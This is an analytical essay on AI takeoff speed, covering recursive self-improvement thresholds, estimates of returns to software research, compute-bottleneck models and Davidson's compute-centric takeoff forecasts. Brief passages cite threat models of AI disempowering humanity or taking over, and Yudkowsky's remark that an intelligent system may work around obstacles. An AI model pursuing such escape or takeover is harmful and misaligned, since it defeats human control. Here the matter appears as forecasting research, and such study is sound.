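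A sudden change of method could make earlier readings useless. Fermi approached the threshold in small steps, so each reading helped predict the next. In Burtsev's model, a new architecture or scientific insight can create more room for progress, and the reproduction number then jumps. Someone who had watched *k* rise slowly from 0.2 to 0.3 with the old method would have no warning if the new one started at 1.5. Byrnes expects something like this, since the brain-like AI he describes would not develop from the systems that companies now measure.

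Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could predict the threshold for AI as Fermi did for the pile. Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate it, but nobody in 2013 had a comparable understanding of what makes a thinking system better. Yudkowsky added that an intelligent system may find ways around an obstacle, unlike the pile's bricks, which don't try to push a control rod back out.

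Even a rough measurement of *k* would help, because it would show how near the threshold is, which the argument from AI revenue can't do. If *k* had reached 0.8 and the economy still looked ordinary, that would favour the fast-takeoff view. Patel (2026) describes such a world in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but that AI research suits current training because its results are easy to check. He expects progress in this area to bring, in a single year, as much improvement as separated OpenAI's GPT-3 from GPT-6, before AI can do most other jobs. If he is right, the economy will still look ordinary before the threshold, even while much is happening inside AI companies.

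### From the gain factor to returns on research

Economists have approached the question through a number, *r*, that they can estimate from human research. It is the number of times software efficiency (the useful work a given amount of computing yields) doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed the same.

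In a toy model of self-improvement, research consists of writing papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes three quarters as long as the one before, the whole infinite series takes only eight months. The dividing line between these cases is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before. The number of AIs has also doubled, so every doubling takes two months.

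By the definition of *r*, efficiency is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power *r*, so doubling efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the last. But after each doubling, the hardware runs twice as many AI researchers, which halves the time a given amount of effort takes. In general, then, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

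At *r* = 0.7, each doubling of software efficiency needs 2.69 times as much effort as the one before, but the workforce has only doubled, so it takes about 35% longer. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort and takes about 11% less time. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the first three take 125 days at *r* = 0.7, 90 days at *r* = 1 and about 80 days at *r* = 1.2. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take 4.4 years at *r* = 0.7, 300 days at *r* = 1 and about 190 days at *r* = 1.2.

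When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the gain factor *k* equals *r*, because software that is 1% more efficient supplies 1% more research effort, which in time makes software another *r*% more efficient. The feedback is weaker while people still do much of the research. If software that is 1% more efficient raises total research effort by only *s*%, then *k* equals *s* times *r*.

| Extra research effort from 1% better software (*s*) | *k* if *r* = 0.8 | Improvement multiplied by | *k* if *r* = 1.2 | Improvement multiplied by |
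|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| 0.5% | 0.40 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 0.8% | 0.64 | 2.8 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 5 | 1.20 | no limit |

In the first row, a world where self-improvement will eventually run away looks almost the same as one where it never will. The difference becomes large only when AI contributes most of the research. Two people who disagree about *r* could therefore both make accurate, nearly identical forecasts for years.

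But the dispute about *r* is separate from the one about takeoff, since neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky would be surprised by an *r* above 1.

### Estimates of *r*

Forecasters can estimate *r* before AI automates research, because the same calculation works for human researchers. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months and effort doubles every eighteen, *r* is about 2.

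The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each change improves its play and record how many tests they run on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts the gains in play into equivalent increases in computing time and uses the number of tests as the measure of effort. It estimates *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is a little below 1, but the data don't rule out a value above 1.

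For four other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing papers. Eth and Davidson list the central estimates as 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), 1.1 for linear programming (a kind of optimization) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. None was statistically distinguishable from 1, and Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result.

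Eth and Davidson start from these figures and add a cruder one for algorithms in general. A typical algorithm has improved by about 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7% a year, which suggests an *r* of around 4. They then adjust upward because most of the data cover only training efficiency, leaving out improvements made after training and entirely new abilities. They think accounting for either one could plausibly double *r*. Their best guess is between 1 and 4, but the adjustments that push it so clearly above 1 are judgments.

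Davidson published a second estimate with Thomas Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They put *r* at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. One reader objected that half the inputs to another of their estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that the formal presentation would make such numbers look like evidence. The objection is fair, although the wide range around *r* at least shows how uncertain that estimate is.

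Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made the first estimate of *r* for language models in this series. Using published papers as the measure of research effort, they got 1.89, with a 90% range entirely above 1. They also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. They estimate that staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, computing about 3.7-fold and software efficiency about threefold. If computing makes up two thirds of research effort, as they estimate from company spending, *r* is about 0.96.

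In September and October 2026, discussion moved from one number toward several. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that earlier work used the wrong kind of efficiency. An AI company's supply of automated researchers depends on how efficiently it can run models, but most of the data measure how efficiently it can train them. He combines one estimate of running efficiency with three of training efficiency and finds that efficiency doubles about every 9.0 months. The number of staff at leading companies has doubled about every 9.7 months. The ratio of these growth rates gives an *r* of 1.07.

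| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted upward | none given | 1–4 |
| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
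| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1 because *r* is a ratio between two fast growth rates of similar size, and nobody knows either rate well. The four studies that Tadepalli combines illustrate this uncertainty. Taken alone, the one based on the cost of running models would put *r* at about 1.36. A study of 231 language models would put it at 1.15, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7 to 2.1. The lowest value, about 0.1, would come from a study whose researchers retrained old designs with and without particular innovations and found that nearly all the gain came from changes that help only at larger scale.

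Research effort is just as hard to count. Ideas cross between fields. Language models, for example, depend on a technique that came largely out of computer vision, so a count of papers on language alone misses some of the work behind them. A count of one company's staff misses academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic effort has grown more slowly than effort at AI companies, in which case the true *r* would be higher than their estimate.

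Accounting for experiments, however, lowers *r*. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and *r* is supposed to describe a scenario in which the hardware doesn't grow. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing makes up two thirds of research effort and only the other third can multiply, *r* falls to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1. The correction depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from a decade of data on four AI companies. Their results range from hardly at all to quite easily, depending on how they set up the model.

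The published figures don't show whether the real value is above or below 1, and they make it hard to be confident either way. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all his other inputs would remove 24%.

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have got most of what they can from old data and should run experiments. A company could give its teams randomly sized computing budgets and see which teams find more improvements. Another experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better training data, since an explosion may be less likely if most of the progress does. Patel has since paid for such a study, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the progress than design did. But Patel adds that the data improved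 mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text, which AI researchers, and so perhaps AI, can work on without outside experts.

AI could also help design and build chips, creating a second feedback loop that is slower than the software one. Davidson has estimated that *r* for computer hardware was about 7 historically and about 5 for the chips used in AI, though both estimates may be too high. Epoch AI points out that software and hardware together could produce accelerating growth under much weaker conditions than software alone. This growth might resemble the reaction in Fermi's pile, which had passed the threshold as a whole but not through its fast part alone, so the slow part set the pace.

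### Whether research has a single threshold

All these estimates assume that the future depends on whether a single number is above or below 1. Critics doubt that real research works like this, and people disagree about what the threshold is, so a claim that AI has crossed it could mean several things. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, charted the terms that writers since Good have used for the process and found that most were never reused. Some writers mean a rate of growth and others a stage of automation. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the threshold as an ability that a system must have before its improvements can build on one another.

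The line at *r* = 1 also divides outcomes less sharply than it seems to. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware combined. With a first doubling of three days and *r* at 0.9, the first year would yield about five years of progress at today's rate. Both cases count as fizzles because *r* is below 1. An *r* above 1 can't last either, since it must fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. How far a takeoff goes therefore depends on the starting speed and the distance to that limit as well as on *r*.

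In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number never exceeds about 1.06 and drops below 1 long before AGI, yet AGI arrives after 13 years instead of the 24 it would take without feedback. The self-amplifying phase can end this way and begin again after a breakthrough. An industry can also be in this phase when no company in it has reached the threshold. Suppose two laboratories each have a gain factor of 0.7, and each unit of improvement in one also brings 0.4 units in the other. Then one unit of improvement in both brings 1.1 units in each in the next round. Someone who measured *k* inside one company would wrongly conclude that the process was dying away.

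Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects to how these models treat time. The formula for *r* allows doublings to become as short as you like, so the models predict infinite progress by a fixed date whenever *r* is above 1. But people or AIs have to design, train and test each new system. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, a term he borrows from population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If a generation takes at least a week, for example, only a limited number fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so progress can't become infinite within the year.

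Growth can still be faster than exponential, which may be fast enough for practical purposes. But Ord shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink toward zero quickly enough. An endless series of generations lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would take two years in total, while one with generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would never finish. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten the loop without limit. Burtsev similarly concludes that with a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, an improvement can at most double every six months, no matter how much a company spends.

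Tadepalli replaces the single threshold with two. He rejects the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, which determines how much work it does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. An explosion requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to exceed 1.

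He estimates the return on capability from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He puts the return at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, after allowing for the part of this trend that came from more computing. The return on efficiency is 1.07, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his 200,000 simulations, but he says this is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the computing that experiments need, and it counts superhuman research judgment only as a gain in efficiency.

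Tadepalli's process can also pass its thresholds while people still do some of the research, because his model never reaches full automation. At his central estimate, nobody would notice the crossing at first. That estimate puts the lower return at 1.07, so doubling all the research ever done would eventually make progress only about 5% faster, far too small a change to detect in the data companies now have.

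## Bottleneck models: why effects may stay small until the last tasks are automated

A long quiet period doesn't require any feedback. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do half of the work instantly while the other half takes as long as before. The project now takes 50 days, half the original time. At 90%, it takes 10 days (10 times as fast), and at 99%, it takes one day (100 times as fast). In general, when a fraction *f* of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*).

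If AI takes over ten percentage points of the original work each year, the project goes twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year AI takes over the last of the work, and human labor no longer limits the project's speed. AI improves at a steady pace, but most of the benefit comes at the end. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a precursor with most of the technology may have little of the effect. An AI that does 95% of the work makes the project 20 times as fast, compared with 200 times for an AI that does 99.5%.

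But "steady" automation can also mean that AI takes over half of the remaining human work each year. The speed-up is then 2x, 4x and 8x in successive years, which is exponential growth without a surge at the end. Tadepalli assumes a similar pattern. He estimates that each doubling in the length of the tasks AI can complete automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. He had to infer this from task lengths because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it published only the totals.

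### When experiments are scarce

Since AI research depends on experiments, extra researchers are little help if they are all waiting for chips, unless good thinking can replace some of the experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a formula that economists use for whole economies:

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

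Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour by people and AI, and *a* is the weight on computing. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and computing can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0, more labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. Below 0, labour alone can raise the pace only up to a ceiling.

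The formula implies this ceiling because, when ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero as *L* grows without limit, leaving only the computing term. With equal weights and *K* fixed at 1, the pace approaches 2^(−1/ρ). Unlimited labour therefore raises the pace 2-fold when ρ is −1 and 32-fold when ρ is −0.2.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | With unlimited labour |
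|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, someone who thinks ρ is −0.2 expects progress to go 2.8 times as fast, and someone who thinks it is 0 expects 3.2 times, a difference that would be very hard to detect in practice. With a million times the labour, the first expects progress to go 24 times as fast and the second 1,000 times. Their disagreement therefore makes little difference to their forecasts until AI supplies nearly all the labour.

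Forethought treats the weight *a* as less important than ρ, but *a* also changes the ceiling a great deal. If *a* is two thirds, in line with Ho and Whitfill's figure for computing's share of research effort, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2 and from 1,024 to 58 at ρ = −0.1.

A ceiling also rules out most routes to runaway software progress on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu show that when ρ is below 0, software progress can explode only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible. Progress could still become several times faster before reaching the ceiling.

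### Estimates from AI companies

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A σ of 1 corresponds to ρ = 0, and any σ below 1 implies a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu studied how four companies changed their mix of people and chips as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond to this change by buying many more chips per employee. The data consist of 27 yearly observations up to 2024, covering DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies no ceiling.

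Their other version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Computing has become cheaper, but the largest models have grown so quickly that each such experiment now costs more. With this change, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

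Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gives similar results of 2.30 and −0.01. Whitfill and Wu report similar findings in all their checks, but when they calculate the price of computing differently, the baseline σ drops to 0.89. This is just below 1 and, with equal weights, implies a ceiling of about 300-fold.

The data on research computing are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would not change σ. But if the ratio drifted, both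 estimates of σ could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong because it effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

Whitfill and Wu are among the nine economists who wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Like Ho and Whitfill, it proposes randomized experiments, but ones that vary labour as well as computing, perhaps using AI labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. In the formula with equal weights, however, doubling labour raises the pace by 33% at ρ = −1, 40% at −0.2 and 41% at 0. These figures are so close that managers are unlikely to be able to tell them apart, and a useful experiment would need much larger changes in labour.

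Two benchmarks of AI researchers provide indirect evidence about bottlenecks. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research topics with OpenAI's Codex agent on much more powerful chips. The average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that poor experiment design, not computing, was the limit. That may be true only of weak researchers, who can't make good use of extra computing. In *TasteVal* (2026), the quality of research by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0, expressed as a multiple of computing, rose as the model did more thinking. One of the four settings tested made the model keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. This suggests that thinking can replace some experiments, but four settings of one model show little about where the gains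 would end.

Company accounts could also help estimate ρ. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends tracking computing's share of research spending, which companies could easily report. But companies would also have to separate the computing that runs AI researchers from the computing that runs experiments. If AI labour became much cheaper and experiments took a growing share of the budget, that would be evidence that ρ is below 0. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running AI researchers.

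### Whether companies can work around the bottleneck

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, Epoch AI used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about sixfold. Forethought doubts that this figure applies to AI research, because a washing machine factory can't redesign its work as freely as an AI company can. With abundant labour, an AI company could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early.

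Such changes take time, and most estimates of ρ cover periods too short for firms to make them. Over longer periods, ρ appears to be closer to 0. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. It also notes that the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold in the usual data, which don't show the effect of making workers smarter rather than adding more of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly warns that growth models may not apply to extremely large amounts of research labour. These are good reasons to distrust the sixfold ceiling, though the true ceiling could be either lower or higher.

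Forethought also argues that researchers need experiments rather than chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that these models keep growing. Forethought answers that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet progress didn't slow down. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero, because then nothing could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because companies also hired many more researchers in those years.

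A Forethought note concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because its author finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible. On that view, limited computing power would slow an intelligence explosion only in its later stages. The note gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists have made the same argument about whole economies. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled AI as a continuation of past automation. In their model, tasks machines can't do may hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates production of both goods and ideas. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds on this work and calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

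They first suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, while nothing else changes. This multiplies GDP by (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ now describes how well one task can replace another. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the result is the same as in the formula for speeding up a project. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so making machines infinitely productive at it would add only about 2% at that σ. Cognitive labour accounts for about a third of GDP, and the same change there would add about 19% at their preferred σ of 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 240% at 0.75.

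In these figures, the replaced workers stay idle. If they could all move into the remaining work and be as useful there as the people and machines already doing it, the 19% would rise to about 78%. Since many of them would need retraining, the lower figure may be reasonable for the first few years and too low after that.

History gives some support to the idea of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Charles Jones's observation that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year.

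Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation helps people find new ideas, which speed up automation. In the first version, machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have in American private business. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

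The dates are speculative. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past, a measurement they call heroic. Both versions also assume machines will keep improving at their historical rate, while many AI researchers expect much faster improvement. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to how seriously they take weak links.

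Even in the version where income becomes infinite, growth rises for more than thirty years first, which would probably satisfy Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff. Weak links delay the large effects of AI, but whether those effects then arrive suddenly depends on how fast AI automates the last few tasks.

### A late surge or a lasting limit

Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation with three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do every task, 3% of tasks always need people, or the human share keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. In the private business version, growth becomes explosive under the first assumption, falls back to about 0.5% a year under the second, and accelerates slowly under the third. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

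In the project example, if 5% of the work will always need people, the speed-up can never exceed twentyfold. Someone who believes this and someone who expects full automation both predict a twofold speed-up when AI does half of the work and a fivefold one when it does 80%. Small effects at those stages are therefore equally likely whether a late surge or a lasting limit follows.

Even if bottlenecks limit output permanently, that limit could be high. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that permanent bottlenecks would allow massive temporary gains in output. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, infinite productivity at 95% of tasks multiplies output by 3.6 when σ is 0.3 and by 20 when σ is 0.5.

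A person can therefore believe, as Christiano does, that AI's abilities will improve smoothly and still expect a fast takeoff in its effects. For that person, an ordinary economy in 2026 is no sign that AI is weak or that its abilities will jump later. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay AI's benefits while making its dangers arrive sooner, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP and still help someone hack the financial system.

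Bottlenecks in AI research may also ease before those in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets better at improving AI without getting much better at most other work. They roughly calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by 15%. They estimate the current figure at about 9%, which corresponds to a gain factor of about 0.6, and think it has been rising. If the estimate is right, AI research has come much of the way to that threshold while AI's measured contribution to GDP has stayed small, which fits the fast-takeoff view better than the slow one.

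They also warn that the speedup in research may be temporary. For example, if AI improves only the code that runs calculations on chips, and that code already reaches half of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress would then slow again until AI could help with other parts of research.

The list of tasks that still need people would be a better guide than total output to whether a late surge is coming. A surge becomes more likely if each new generation of models automates some of the tasks that looked hardest, but if the same few tasks remain through several generations, the evidence favours a lasting limit.

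## Large investment in compute before human-level AI

Spending on computing power is easier to observe than the list of tasks that still need people, and proponents of slow takeoff made an early prediction about it. *MIRI Conversations*, a retrospective essay on the 2021 exchanges between Christiano and Yudkowsky, describes slow takeoff as a continuous increase in both AI investment and capabilities.

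The prediction follows from Christiano's claim that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI comes first. Suppose a $1 billion training run would produce a system that earns $100 billion a year. On the slow-takeoff view, a $500 million run would already have produced one that earned tens of billions. Companies that saw this would have bid for chips and staff until the leading projects were spending far more than $1 billion, so nobody would have the chance to jump to $100 billion a year cheaply. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that the crazy part would be someone spending $1 billion and then earning $100 billion a year, let alone someone spending $100 million and taking over the world. He also said he had specifically predicted a large short-term rise in AI investment.

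### Who expected a small project

In his 2018 essay, Christiano described the fast-takeoff view as one in which a small group makes a breakthrough. Yudkowsky held a similar view, though his best-known statement of it doesn't mention money. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate that began in 2008, quotes him as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and by "local" he meant that one AI would pull far ahead of everything else. A very expensive AI could also do this.

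The low cost is clearer in Yudkowsky's 2011 scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement". *Tracing the steps*, a set of notes on these arguments, describes the system as starting very small, improving itself and outcompeting the rest of the world. Byrnes (2025) recalls in *Foom & Doom 1* that such scenarios, with a small team and very little computing power, were common a decade or two ago, especially from Yudkowsky.

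According to the review of the debate, anyone who believed Yudkowsky would have been extremely surprised by how much computing the last decade of AI progress used. One reader objected that people in 2008 could have got a long way with the hardware of the time if someone had sent them today's research papers. That may be true, but the forecast was about what would happen, not what was possible. Yudkowsky has since conceded that deep learning scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than in the picture he presented to Hanson. Hanson deserves only part of the credit, since he admired Cyc, a project to write down human knowledge by hand, which is nothing like training a modern model.

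By 2021 Yudkowsky had stopped making such forecasts. He told Christiano that he cared much less about how much money was invested in a company like Intel and hadn't tried to become an expert on it. Byrnes still expects a cheap breakthrough, but from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), quantified the investment argument in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably automate a task within a year if they made it a priority, and that there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. World output was about $100 trillion, and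 about half of it went to labour, so automating 20% of tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

His best guess is that training the 100% system takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% system, though he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is thin. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests a factor of about 100,000, while the relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about 100.

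He then estimates how fast developers would cover this distance. He treats the effective compute of the largest training run as the product of three factors: spending, computation per dollar and software efficiency. Effective compute rises about 5.5-fold in a year if spending triples, computation per dollar grows 1.3-fold and software becomes 1.4 times as efficient. At that rate, a 10,000-fold rise would take a little over five years.

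Davidson uses "wake up" to mean the moment when governments and large companies grasp what AI could be worth. He assumes this happens by the time AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. From then on, investment grows about as fast as the world can build chip factories, and the number of chips doubles roughly every three years. The largest training run also uses a growing share of those chips, up to a limit of about 10%.

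Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe feedback loops in which automation speeds up AI progress. Better AI automates more tasks, which has more economic impact and attracts more investment, which pays for better AI. Better AI also speeds up hardware research, which makes computing cheaper, and in the full model it speeds up software research too. Davidson estimates that automating half of all tasks would multiply output by between 2 and 8, depending on how severely the remaining human tasks limit it.

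| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI automation added, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | median 3, with 80% between 0.8 and 12.5 |
| Davidson's own judgment | median 3, with 80% between 0.3 and 20 |

Adding automation cuts the time from 12 years to 5. Davidson's own range is wider than the simulated one because he allows for sudden jumps in ability and for practical delays, which the model omits. All these figures describe what AI could do. He expects actual use to spread more slowly if people keep control of AI, with perhaps ten years between AI doing 20% of economic tasks and more than 95%.

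In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson agrees with Christiano that progress will probably be continuous, but he gives a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. Although he expects investment to surge, he also gives about a 15% chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the economy, an outcome close to what the fast-takeoff view predicts.

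A sudden increase in spending can even cause a fast takeoff. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that the largest training run of 2022 could have been 1,000 to 10,000 times bigger without anyone making more chips. He expected this room for growth to shrink to between 10-fold and 100-fold by 2030. If one company bought most of a year's output from Nvidia, or from the chip manufacturer TSMC, it might suddenly make the largest run 100 times bigger. If going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them also took only 100 times more compute, that single purchase would be enough. Heavy spending in earlier years uses up this room for growth, which is a version of Christiano's argument about competition.

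The later software research described above changes one of Davidson's inputs much more than another. In 2023 he assumed an *r* of about 1.25, close to the 1.2 in his later paper with Houlden. But he also assumed that software for training human-level AI doubles in efficiency every two and a half years, which he called conservative. More recent estimates of the doubling time for language models are between six and nine months. He said a faster pace would bring human-level AI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff.

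Davidson's model also predicts a faster takeoff if human-level AI arrives early. His median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043. When he assumed that training such an AI needs about 100,000 times less computation, the median date moved to 2034 and the median length of takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. Easier training narrows the gap between useful AI and AI that can do all cognitive tasks. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will match the best human AI researchers in 2027, Davidson's model points to a faster takeoff than his headline figure.

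### GATE and spending in advance

Davidson chose the growth rates of investment by judgment and called these assumptions hacky. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, calculates investment from the returns it would bring. In the model, money buys effective compute, which determines what tasks AI can do and how cheaply. Automation then raises output, part of which goes back into AI. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. By default, the planner knows in advance how automation will unfold.

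Epoch AI reports that the planner's investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level of early 2025, and that it comes before AI produces much of value. The world pays about $50 trillion a year for labour, so a planner who is sure that AI will eventually do all of this work gains a great deal by automating it sooner.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the model's optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Actual investment was about 0.2% of world output by Epoch AI's own comparison, so the model's figure was more than a hundred times too high as a forecast. Initial investment fell only from 24% to about 15% of output when investors in the model were uncertain about how much AI can automate and AI companies captured only part of the benefit of their research. Potlogea and Ho suggest that real investors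 may fear regulation or high taxes, or may see something that the model omits. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

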